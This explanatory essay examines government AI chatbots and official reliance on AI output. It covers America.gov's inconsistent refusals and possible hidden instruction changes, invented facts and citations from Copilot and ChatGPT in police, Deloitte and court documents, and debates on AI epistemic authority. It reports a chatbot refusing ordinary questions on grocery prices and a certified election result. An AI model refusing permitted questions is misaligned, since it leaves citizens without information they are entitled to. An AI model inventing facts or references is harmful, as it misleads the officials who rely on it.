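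There is reason to suspect that somebody changed the chatbot's instructions, because the refusals started within hours of embarrassing answers and used similar language about political questions. The phrase "including election results" also sounds like a written rule, although a model could have produced it when explaining a more general one. If officials did add a rule, it protected Trump poorly, since the chatbot kept contradicting him about inflation. The chatbot also refused a question about grocery prices but was answering such questions again that evening, which would fit a rule that was too broad at first and that somebody then narrowed, but would fit other explanations too.

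David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, suggested that the replies may have differed by chance. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently under the same instructions. This matters most for questions close to the edge of a rule. Suppose the system prompt tells a model to avoid political commentary, and someone asks whether members of Congress got a 21% pay raise in 2022. The question is about a budget, which is official information, but also about politicians and a partisan dispute, so the model may treat it as a budget question one time and as a political question the next.

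Chance alone fits the pattern rather badly. Lotz and the editor in New Jersey each asked three questions and received six refusals between them. If every reply had an independent 50% chance of being a refusal, six in a row would happen about 1.6% of the time:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.016

A higher chance of refusal would make the six refusals more likely but the answers elsewhere less likely. However, the replies may not have been independent, because a model that has just refused one question in a conversation is probably more likely to refuse the next.

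The replies may also have been cached copies. America.gov tells users that it may store some answers for up to two hours and give them to others who ask the same thing. One accidental refusal could then reach other people who asked the same question that morning. Caching could also make a deliberate change look inconsistent, because some users would still receive the old answer after the new rule took effect. But caching doesn't explain why the chatbot first refused, and with a two-hour limit it can't by itself explain why answers differed from one morning to the next.

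Nesting also suggested that Gemini and Grok handle such questions differently. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found a difference on elections, rating 84% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's responses accurate, specific and complete, compared with 66% of Grok 4.3's. Those figures don't measure how often a model refuses to answer, and America.gov may run other versions. If the site sent some users to Gemini and others to Grok, that could explain different replies at the same moment. It could explain the changes over time only if the site also changed how it divided the questions.

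The wording of a question also affected the response. In Florida, an Axios reporter got different responses when asking who had won and when asking what federal sources said about who had won. But mentioning official sources did not guarantee an answer. Lotz was refused when she asked what official government documents say about January 6.

Several of these causes could have operated together. Nesting's explanation itself assumes a rule about politics, which could have been in place from the start or added during Trump's speech. Chance might then have determined which borderline questions got through, and caching might have spread the results. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

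The White House told reporters that America.gov would "continue to be updated" to provide accurate and reliable information, without confirming or denying a change to the chatbot's instructions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, did not immediately respond when Axios asked about the chatbot's guardrails. The chatbot told Axios that it could not share its internal instructions.

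Outside researchers could have learned more by sending the same few questions from many places every ten minutes, with small changes in wording to avoid stored answers. A jump in refusals everywhere at the same minute would have pointed to a change by the operator, while a steady mixture of refusals and answers would have pointed to chance. But the test could not have shown who ordered a change or why. A dated public record of every change to the chatbot's instructions would have answered most of the question immediately.

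### The operator's hidden controls

An operator such as the US government can influence an answer at several stages, and the user sees none of them. The operator can use the system prompt to make the model avoid certain subjects. A separate program can block a question before the model receives it, or replace the model's reply afterwards. The operator also chooses the model and which documents the model can search. A change to any of these can take effect in minutes and apply to every user.

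Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, told Axios that the refusals could be due to chance, but that the guardrails could also be making the output "ideologically aligned with what the president or his party wants". Users would see the same output in either case. The suppliers also have some influence, and hidden changes to Grok's instructions had already altered its answers on X.

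OPM's FWD Chat, launched eight days after America.gov, shows users more of how it works. It answers questions about the federal workforce, such as how many people agencies hired last year. Its model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, translates each question into SQL, a language for searching databases, instead of answering from memory. Software then runs that search on the agency's records. Under each successful answer, users can open a panel with the exact SQL, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026).

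This makes one kind of error easy to find. If someone asks about permanent staff and the search also counts temporary staff, anyone who reads SQL can see the mistake. The check works because the answer is a number from a single table. FWD Chat cannot yet combine tables. A question about January 6 can't be answered with a similar query, although America.gov could show which pages and rules it had used.

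Even an open search can only find what is in the data. Bernhard Kluger, a former OPM official, pointed out that FWD Chat could not provide the number of probationary employees the government dismissed in 2025. The Trump administration had carried out mass dismissals of these employees, who are new or recently promoted. FedScoop does not report that anyone left the answer out on purpose, and OPM says the chatbot still lacks some of its data, but a citizen who asks still gets no answer, just as if the chatbot had refused.

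Choosing a chatbot's source documents may give an operator more lasting control than writing its system prompt. The answer on climate change began by referring to "federal climate-science pages". If an agency rewrote or deleted those pages, a chatbot that followed them faithfully would change its answer without any change to its instructions. Official sources can also conflict, in which case a person or the system has to choose which name or figure to use. America.gov identified the Pentagon as the headquarters of the Department of Defense a year after Trump signed an order to rebrand the department as the Department of War.

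### Malaysia's official fact-checker

America.gov gives verdicts on political claims because people happen to ask for them, while Malaysia has a government chatbot made for fact-checking. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission, the country's communications regulator, launched the Artificial Intelligence Fact-check Assistant (AIFA) in January 2025. It answers in Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil and draws on Sebenarnya.my, a fact-checking website the regulator has run since 2017.

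The narrower scope has advantages. A user who forwards a familiar rumour about a cash payment needs a quick, reliable verdict, and the experiments with PolitiFact's articles showed that a chatbot with a good archive can repeat one. New claims remain a problem for any chatbot that relies on such an archive.

AIFA depends more on its operator than America.gov does. America.gov summarises material from many agencies, some of which collect data with considerable independence from the president. AIFA relies on verdicts published by the body that runs it, which also enforces the rules on online content. This hardly matters for a hoax about a fake government grant, because the ministry concerned knows whether the grant exists. But when someone alleges that an official has lied and the verdict is based on the ministry's denial, the user learns little more than that the ministry denies it.

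An average accuracy score for AIFA would mix these two cases. A more useful test would score ordinary rumours separately from claims on which a court, an auditor or journalists later proved the government wrong. The second score would show whether the chatbot can do what America.gov did on its first morning.

### Refusal as an editorial decision

When a government chatbot refuses a question, it influences what the public knows by leaving something out, as newspapers sometimes do. The reports on America.gov's first two days describe answers that contradicted Trump and refusals to answer, but none describes an answer that endorsed one of his false claims. Refusing to answer is an easier way to protect a politician than making a false statement, which critics can disprove. Federal purchasing rules that call for truthful AI don't obviously prevent such refusals, since a refusal contains no falsehood.

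America.gov had produced the evidence about the 2020 election a few hours before these refusals, so they were different from abstention. Calling the result "political commentary" also put a certified count in the same category as an opinion about tax policy. A reader who didn't know the result could reasonably conclude that it was still in dispute.

It is not known whether many readers conclude this. The experiments with headlines did not test refusals made because a question was political, or refusals from a government.

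Governments have good reasons to keep official chatbots out of politics. Taxpayers of all parties fund them, and a future administration could use them for propaganda. Designers may also want them to concentrate on passports and pensions, which are already difficult to handle. A government could reasonably bar its chatbot from discussing elections at all and send people to the National Archives instead.

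For that to be fair, the operator would have to publish the rule in advance and apply it whether the answer helps or hurts the people in power. America.gov's refusals did not meet this standard. On 30 September it refused to discuss fraud in the 2020 election but answered a question about inflation under Biden, which is at least as political. The inconsistency may have been accidental, but users had no published rule to judge it by. The refusal on grocery prices is the hardest to defend, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes those figures so that people can look them up.

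When a chatbot refuses to answer, it should also tell people where else to look. If the chatbot had declined to discuss the election but linked to the official count, the reader would have missed only a sentence of summary. Without a link, the reader has to search the 29,000 websites that America.gov was supposed to replace.

The changes became public only because many reporters were asking the same questions on the day of the launch. If a chatbot began refusing questions on a subject such as pesticide limits when few people were checking, the change might go unnoticed for months. Full Fact's method of asking chatbots the same questions every day would catch it, but only if those questions covered pesticides.

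### From answers to applications

At the launch of America.gov, Trump signed an executive order requiring agencies to connect many of their services to the site, according to Robles's *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* (2026). From early 2027, people should be able to use it for forms, applications and renewals, including enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Gebbia described this as moving "from answers to actions". Legum notes that it is unclear whether or when the service will work as advertised.

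The administration has continued to promote the project. At a Google conference on 20 October, GSA head Ed Forst called America.gov his "moonshot" and said that more people would "do more with the government" if it succeeded, as Will reported in *Google launches Gemini for government services as new ‘agentic solution’* (2026). His remarks, as Will reports them, did not address the refusals. OPM plans to integrate FWD Chat into the site. At the conference, Google introduced a version of Gemini for federal, state and local agencies, with tools for interpreting policy and dealing with the public, so more official chatbots may soon depend on the same few models.

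Inconsistent answers will matter more once the site handles applications. Someone who can't get a reply about the 2020 election can quickly find the result elsewhere, but a wrong answer about a Medicare deadline may cause someone to miss it. Two people in identical circumstances could also get different help because of chance, wording or which model replied. Caching is usually harmless, but if a deadline passes at midnight, an answer stored at 11 p.m. saying that people can apply today could still be shown at 12:30 a.m.

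Even a small error rate would also affect many people. Google says its technology will help more than 100 million people use public resources through the site. If each of them asked one question and the chatbot wrongly refused one in a thousand, 100,000 people would go without an answer. Mistakes might also affect some groups more than others. ISD found that chatbots' accuracy on general election questions dropped by 16% in Spanish, often because the answers left out exceptions or details that voters needed. People applying for benefits also need that sort of detail.

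A rule against discussing politics could also cause trouble, because governments argue about many of the programmes people apply for. America.gov refused to answer a question about the price of groceries on its first afternoon. A similar misjudgement in 2027 could stop someone from finding out whether they qualify for food stamps. The site will need a way to pass such people to a human official who can see what the chatbot told them.

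## Public bodies that relied on unchecked output

When officials copy a model's output into a briefing, a report or a court order, readers see only the institution's name, whereas users of America.gov know that a chatbot wrote the answer. In 2025 a British police force, a consultancy working for the Australian government and two American federal judges all issued false statements in this way. Inquiries and official letters describe what happened in unusual detail, but much of the record consists of explanations by the people responsible.

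### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 the English football club Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any visiting fans. The city council's Safety Advisory Group, which advises on safety at sports grounds, had barred them on the recommendation of West Midlands Police. The police mainly cited disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. Their written report to the group also listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the United Kingdom, but that match never took place.

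The chief constable at the time explained the error in a letter to Parliament (Guildford, 2026). On 5 September 2025 the force's intelligence manager had used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to research when Maccabi last played in the country. The silver commander, who plans the tactics of a police operation, received the result by email that day and noted it in the operational plan. The intelligence manager also presented it on 17 September to the gold group, which sets the overall strategy. Five weeks later the match appeared in the report to the Safety Advisory Group.

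The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) sets out what else happened:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 October 2025 | The gold commander sends the group a letter with false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group bars Maccabi's fans |
| 24 October | The group reconsiders, using the police report that contains the false match |
| 1 December | Guildford tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", not AI |
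| 6 January 2026 | Guildford tells MPs that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | Guildford writes to MPs to say that it came from Copilot |

Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reviewed recordings of the meetings as chief inspector of constabulary and found that the police did not mention the false match on 16 October, so it can't have been among the reasons they gave the group for the original ban. He points out, however, that the commanders would have had their inaccurate information in mind when they decided what to recommend. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the later report "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans". That can only apply to the meeting on 24 October, which the group's chair had called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The report may therefore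 have helped to keep the ban in place.

The West Ham match was also only one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke listed. These are six of them:

| Police report | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | No such match |
| 5,000 officers policed the Ajax match | 1,200, according to Dutch police |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
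| 500–600 fans tore down Palestinian flags | Three recorded incidents involving flags |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

Cooke linked only the first row to Copilot. The Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some key claims about Amsterdam had also come from Copilot, but its report doesn't make clear which ones. People could have made several of the errors without AI. Dutch police told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when talking about a match in Paris, and Guildford called the figure a "professional assumption". An officer had thrown away the handwritten notes of the conversation with the Dutch police after typing them up as an email, so inspectors could not establish exactly what they had been told.

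### Why nobody at the police caught it

Several people had a chance to catch the false match. Cooke found that some of the material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. But the false match came from the intelligence manager, so sending everything through the unit might not have stopped it either.

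Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police. The errors about Amsterdam all exaggerated the disorder or the part Maccabi's fans played in it. Commanders who already considered the fans unusually dangerous had little reason to question such details.

On 9 October the chair of the Safety Advisory Group asked for a clearer rationale for excluding the fans, and the gold commander replied with the letter containing the false claims. The committee thinks the group should have questioned the evidence, since the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. Instead, its requests gave the police opportunities to add further claims. Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a similar mistake, because a longer answer from the same source is not an independent check.

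Karen Bradley, who chairs the committee, told the House of Commons that the force could easily have checked the West Ham match by phoning London's Metropolitan Police (Hansard, *Maccabi Tel Aviv Fan Ban*, 2026). She also said that the force had not authorised AI at the time and was still considering whether to allow it. The committee believes that by 6 January people within the force had disclosed the use of Copilot, but nobody had told Guildford. The committee accepted that he had not deliberately misled it but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

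The Home Secretary said that Guildford no longer had her confidence (AP, *UK government urges police official to quit*). He retired on 16 January, and his acting successor apologised for the force's failings (Morris, 2026). In August the IOPC said it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member found inaccurate information through AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, but it had not decided whether anyone had a case to answer. The inspectorate's final report in September called for checks on AI-assisted intelligence (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

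### Invented references in a welfare report

The intelligence manager had asked Copilot for a fact. In Australia, the consultancy Deloitte ran into trouble with a task that looked far safer.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. Staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool, MyAssist, shortly before delivery, as Deloitte explained in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). They gave the tools two jobs:

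- shorten an existing summary of a court case
- complete and format the draft citations, using a full list of sources and a style guide

The word "complete" may have caused many of the errors. A model that receives an unfinished reference can fill the gaps with a likely title, year or page range. The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, although she had written blog posts with similar titles and a book on the rule of law. It cited an article by Terry Carney with the right journal, year and issue but the wrong title. These details appear in a journalist's questions, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released.

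The report also contained an invented quotation about the evidence needed to claim a debt from a welfare recipient, a serious error in a review of whether a welfare system followed the law. It attributed the quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs, and misspelled the judge's name.

Deloitte wrote that its staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. A further set of papers from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that the department had also looked at the footnotes. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems, of which nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The official described them as initial formatting issues, so colleagues may have read the draft more closely, but the invented works remained in the final version. Checking whether links open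 is useful, but it doesn't test a reference to a book that has no link.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the problem and alerted the press, according to Fortune (2025). He knew the field well enough to notice unfamiliar works. After the Australian Financial Review put questions to the department on 22 August, officials checked the sources one by one. They flagged 13 of the 45 entries in the shorter of Deloitte's two documents, for problems ranging from a wrong date to works they could not find.

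Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. This is plausible for findings based on the system's code, but some of the suggested replacements cast doubt on how the report had used its references. Deloitte suggested replacing a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams on the social security system with a real one about the office of Australia's information commissioner, which could hardly support a passage that had relied on the first. Some references were probably there to make the report look well researched. If so, removing them would not change the findings, but readers had been wrong to take the footnotes as evidence.

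The department and Deloitte also disagreed about what Deloitte had disclosed. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors. The client replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed references but never mentioned AI. The client demanded repayment of the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte had to refund part of its fee.

After Deloitte submitted a proposal that set out the risks, the department had approved a different use of AI, in which a ChatGPT-based tool analysed the system's code. The corrected report disclosed this use, but Deloitte's list of changes includes no disclosure of the citation work that had caused the errors.

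In November Fortune (2025) reported that a second Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, also contained invented research.

### Two withdrawn court orders

Unlike a consultant's report, a court order binds people as soon as a judge issues it. On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal court in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit in which investors accused the directors and officers of the drug company CorMedix of misleading them. An intern had used ChatGPT for the legal research. Neals (2025) wrote that the intern had done so secretly and against the rules of his chambers and the intern's law school.

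The company's lawyers listed errors in the opinion in a letter to the court on 22 July. The errors included quotations that the defendants say are not theirs, quotations that do not appear in the decisions cited, and misstated case outcomes, according to Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals withdrew the opinion. In late August he issued a corrected one that again refused to dismiss the suit, as Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports.

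On 20 July, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order pausing a Mississippi law on diversity programmes. A law clerk had used Perplexity to summarise public documents from the court's file, Wingate (2025) explained. The defendants' lawyers asked for corrections, and the court replaced the order three days after issuing it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes an inquiry into the order. According to the committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, orders by Wingate and a second judge between them misquoted state law and named people who did not appear in the case.

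Both judges normally have staff review every draft several times, partly with software that checks citations. They say an early draft went onto the public record before any of this review. The judges are describing their own chambers' mistakes, and they use almost the same words. If their accounts are right, the cases can't show whether the usual review would have worked. Software that checks case citations would probably miss a false quotation from one of the parties, because someone has to compare the quotation with what that party filed.

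Judge Wingate said the mistakes came from a failure to verify information, not from errors in the core legal reasoning. Judge Neals reached the same result when he ruled again. But the losing side can only challenge the reasons a judge gives, and some of those reasons included made-up material. Both judges removed the faulty versions of their rulings from public view so that nobody would cite them, which is sensible but makes the errors harder for outsiders to study.

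Neals has replaced his spoken instructions with a written ban on generative AI for legal research and drafting. Wingate has a second clerk review each draft and attaches printed copies of all cited cases.

### How human review failed

The people involved gave the models quite different jobs:

| Case | Task given to the model | People who could have checked | Who raised the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
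| West Midlands Police | Find a fact | Intelligence staff, commanders, Safety Advisory Group | Journalists and MPs |
| Deloitte | Shorten a summary, complete citations | Deloitte's reviewers, the department | A legal academic |
| Judge Neals | Research the law | Clerks and the judge | The defendants' lawyers |
| Judge Wingate | Summarise the court's file | Clerks and the judge | The defendants' lawyers |

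The police and the intern used a model to find information, while Deloitte's staff and Wingate's clerk used one to rework material they already had. None of them asked it to check whether a claim was true. Vectara's tests found that current models still add unsupported statements when they summarise a document, even though the correct text is in their input. An official who sees reworking as mere formatting has little reason to reread the source.

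The cases differ from most experiments on automation bias, in which people know that the advice comes from a machine. The intelligence manager knew that the West Ham match came from AI, but to commanders who later read about it in a plan or heard it in a briefing, it looked like a colleague's research. Guildford was still attributing it to a Google search four months later. The commanders may therefore have failed to question the match because they trusted a colleague, as people ordinarily do. A warning to be sceptical of AI would not have helped them unless someone had labelled the match as AI output.

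Adding more reviewers helps only if each of them really checks. If every reviewer has the same chance of catching an error and works independently, then:

chance that an error survives = (1 − chance of catching it) ^ number of reviewers

Three reviewers who each independently catch 60% of errors would together miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%. If the second and third skip the check because they assume the first reviewer did it, 40% of errors survive. The false match passed through an email, an operational plan, a meeting and a report, and each step probably made it look better established to the next reader.

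### How often this happens

Case reports can explain how such failures occur, but they can't provide a rate. The number of cases that become public depends on three quantities:

known cases = uses of AI × share in which an error gets through × share of those errors that someone exposes

Very different error rates could produce identical news coverage. If outsiders exposed a tenth of the errors that got through, ten known cases could come from 1,000 uses with errors in 10% of them, which would be alarming, or from 100,000 uses with errors in 0.1%, which might be better than what staff achieve without AI.

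The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) does not nationally track the action judges take over AI in lawyers' and litigants' filings, though it knows of such cases "anecdotally". One MP told the Commons that the West Midlands affair was, to their knowledge, the first time a public body had used an AI hallucination to make a decision, but Wingate had issued his order three months before the football ban.

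The known cases also involved documents with unusually attentive readers. Opposing lawyers are paid to find mistakes that favour the other side, and academics notice false references to work in their own field. An internal memo about staffing has no such readers. The errors were easy to prove because they concerned simple facts, such as whether a match took place. A model's slightly wrong description of a real judgment could do as much harm, and few people would notice.

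It is also unclear how much worse these institutions did with AI than they would have without it. Guildford's account of the 5,000 officers does not depend on AI, and the force's main failing was to exaggerate one side's behaviour. A fair comparison would require equally close checks of similar documents that staff wrote without a model.

Successful uses rarely lead to an inquiry. Deloitte's approved analysis of the welfare system's code may have been a success, but in its letter Deloitte gave no accuracy figure and didn't say whether any of the errors its reviewers missed were in that analysis. Li and Bakker's AI note writer on X is a better-documented success, at least by raters' judgements of helpfulness. But volunteers could reject its bad notes before X displayed them, and the Safety Advisory Group had no comparable test of the police report.

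## Arguments for and against giving models authority over facts

West Midlands Police got facts wrong when advising on a football match, although they had the authority to give that advice. A chatbot on someone's phone might have got those facts right, but it has no authority to decide anything. As models improve, institutions will face this mismatch between accuracy and authority more often, and will have to decide whether a model that makes fewer mistakes than their staff should settle factual disputes.

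### Reliability, trust and entitlement

Reliability is how often a source is right about a given kind of claim. Trust is people's willingness to believe that source. Entitlement is the right to settle a question for other people, which comes from something like a law, an election or an appointment.

A source can have accuracy, people's trust or the entitlement to decide without having the other two. The Los Angeles caseworkers trusted inaccurate chatbots about as much as accurate ones. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) gives the example of bail, where Magistrate Smith is entitled to set someone's conditions and Joe is not. Joe would still lack that authority if he were better at predicting who will turn up for trial.

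A court can decide which version of the facts will count in a case, but its decision doesn't make that version true. An institution can give a model the same limited authority, for example if a benefits office treats the model's verdict on whether an applicant lived alone in March as final.

### When a verdict becomes power

The philosopher Seth Lazar calls systems of this kind "automatic authorities". *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) defines them as systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely controlling what they can know, what they can have and which options are open to them. The influence on each person may be tiny, but in an evenly divided electorate, moving every voter by a fraction of one per cent could change the result.

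Lazar argues that good ends are not enough to justify such power. The right people must hold it, and they must follow proper procedures, such as treating like cases alike, giving reasons and allowing challenges. During the Covid pandemic, Google and Apple chose a contact-tracing design for phones that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. Lazar thinks the health authorities of democratic countries should have made that choice, even if the companies struck the right balance.

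One could object that a fact-check only provides information, like a thermometer, and doesn't govern anyone. This is a fair point about a chatbot that people consult at home and can ignore, but it is much weaker when someone's benefits stop because of the verdict. Lazar accepts that not every use of AI has to meet the strictest procedural standards, so whether a use must meet them should probably depend on what happens to people who disagree with the model.

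### The case for models

A model can check thousands of claims in the time a journalist takes to check one, and most claims online would otherwise go unchecked. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?*, a philosophy paper that opposes giving AI this role, fairly presents the argument that the combined benefits of many fast checks might outweigh the combined drawbacks, even if the drawbacks are serious.

The paper replies that AI mostly recognises misinformation by its generic features and so handles hard cases badly. This is truer of older classifiers than of a language model that searches for evidence. The paper also replies that developers can test only a very small sample of a system's decisions, which is still true.

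There is also a limit to what speed can achieve:

net benefit = number of verdicts × (share right × good done by a right verdict − share wrong × harm done by a wrong verdict)

Speed increases only the number of verdicts, so a faster model does more damage if its verdicts do more harm than good on average. Suppose a wrong verdict does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, as might happen when an office accuses applicants of lying. The model then has to be right more than 90% of the time to be worth using. For a celebrity rumour, where the harm and the good may be about equal, the threshold would be about 50%.

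Supporters also say that automation applies one standard to everyone, a claim the legal scholar Danielle Citron examined in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She describes benefits software in Colorado that imposed illegal income and asset limits on breast cancer patients and asked food stamp applicants whether they were beggars. Programmers often change rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to, and the software then applies the distorted rules to everyone.

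Language models may not be consistent, as the varying answers from America.gov showed. Defenders can reply that officials vary too, and that an institution can correct a consistent error for everyone at once. Citron agrees that automation could eliminate persistent human errors. However, an institution can correct an error only after someone notices it.

Political acceptance is another advantage of using models. Raters on both the left and the right found AI-written notes on X more helpful than human-written ones. This is useful in practice because a correction settles very little if half the public rejects it. But the ratings are only evidence of trust, and people on both sides can trust a note that is wrong. Popularity also does not give anyone the right to decide matters such as tax disputes.

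Human fact-checkers are an imperfect alternative to models. They sometimes label the same claim differently, and critics accuse them of censorship. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem for developers of AI checkers, which newspapers also face. They need a reliable process to know that a claim is misinformation, but they need to know which claims are misinformation to know that the process is reliable.

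The paper proposes relying on many people who pass on expert knowledge and challenge one another's mistakes. AI could contribute alongside them, but it would not have the authority to decide who is right. Even with that authority, a model that repeated the work of human fact-checkers wouldn't win over people who distrust them. Someone who distrusts PolitiFact has little reason to accept the same verdict from a chatbot that found it on PolitiFact's website.

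### Whether a model can be an epistemic authority

An epistemic authority is a source whose word is itself a reason to believe something, as a doctor's diagnosis is for a patient. According to *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski draws on Joseph Raz's work on authority and holds that people should let an authority's judgement replace their own evidence. Philosophers call this replacement pre-emption.

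The main argument for it is the authority's track record. Suppose a model is right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a user overrules it one time in ten without any talent for spotting its mistakes. The user's accuracy falls to 82%:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Real users can do this badly too, as the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues showed.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects pre-emption for AI, the view that users should replace their own reasons with the system's answer. Users may assume that a successful system has already considered everything they know, when it hasn't. AI also gives fewer warning signs than a human expert, who may hesitate or show self-doubt. And someone who gives up their own reasons for an unexplained answer has no reasons left.

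Lange's alternative is to defer to a proven system by default but to reconsider in four situations. In a benefits office they might look like this:

| Reason to reconsider | Example |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the system's proven field | A model tested on food stamps answers a question about disability benefit |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors | The model keeps quoting last year's rates |
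| A comparably reliable source disagrees | A specialist reads the rule differently |
| The user has evidence the system may have missed | The applicant brings a new letter from a landlord |

Lange believes few current systems deserve this default trust, though some medical imaging systems come close. The advice suits an institution better than an individual. A caseworker can recognise a new letter but may not notice repeated errors, whereas an employer can record them and warn its staff.

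Philosophers also disagree about whether AI can be an expert. Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that it can't have genuine expertise. It can have only a weak form of authority in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from an ethics institute in Zurich. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of authority whether or not it is an expert, and that it may be partly an instrument and partly an expert. This disagreement matters little for a public body, because having a good reason to believe a verdict doesn't give it the right to impose that verdict on someone.

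### Errors that models share

*Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* relies on intermediaries catching one another's mistakes, which works only if they make different ones. Suppose three independent checkers are each right 80% of the time and the majority decides. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three offices check a claim independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If all three instead use one model that is right 80% of the time and gives them the same answer, the majority is also right 80% of the time, because the second and third votes add no independent check.

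| How three offices reach their verdicts | Majority is right | All three are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 89.6% | 0.8% |
| Same answer from one model half the time, independently otherwise | 84.8% | 10.4% |
| Always the same answer from one model | 80% | 20% |

The last column matters most to someone who appeals. If offices judge independently, a person who receives a wrong verdict has a good chance of finding another office that gets it right, but if they share a model, every office repeats the error. Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed this problem, called algorithmic monoculture, in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

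Using models from different companies protects less against errors than it would if the models made mistakes independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If this still holds for today's models, more accurate models may be worse at catching each other's mistakes.

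Copies of a single model add very little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly the errors of such copies go together, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always coincide. The average was about 0.68. A standard formula converts this figure into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4

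Ten copies were therefore worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a market of ten was no more accurate than one copy working alone.

Some of these measurements probably exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two sensible forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will always miss in the same direction, even if neither influences the other. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes more generally that models can seem to agree too much because some questions are hard for all of them.

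If three models fail on the same questions, for whatever reason, an office can't detect those failures by having the models vote. A single model that is right 95% of the time would beat a majority vote of three independent human checkers who are each right 80% of the time, since their vote would be right 89.6% of the time. Real checkers may fall short of that figure because people share errors too, for instance when several newspapers reprint one agency report. An institution could reasonably choose the single model for first decisions, but appeals should go to someone who examines the documents without seeing the model's answer.

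### Who answers for a verdict

A model can't be held accountable for its verdict. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, accept this but point out that the law can hold its users, its provider and the body that deploys it accountable. Police similarly defend breathalyser readings in court. An institution could name an official responsible for each verdict.

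Holding an official responsible for a model's verdict works only if the official can find out how the model reached it and can reverse it. Guildford answered to Parliament for the false West Ham match and twice gave MPs the wrong explanation of where it came from. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even correct decisions look arbitrary without reasons that people can understand, and calls the result "governance by no one".

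Citron proposes that systems keep an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each decision. Officials who hear appeals should be trained in automation bias and explain in detail how far they relied on the computer. Agencies should test the software before launch and after every policy change, using cases written by independent experts, and should require suppliers to publish the code. The tests would carry over well to language models. Publishing the code would reveal much less about a language model, because its answers depend on billions of learned numbers and on its current instructions.

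When American courts weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit, Citron also wants them to count the benefit to other people affected by the same software flaw. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a flaw, and the claimant stands to lose $3,000. The expert looks far too expensive for that one case. But if the same flaw would cost 1,000 other people $3,000 each, finding it is worth about $3 million.

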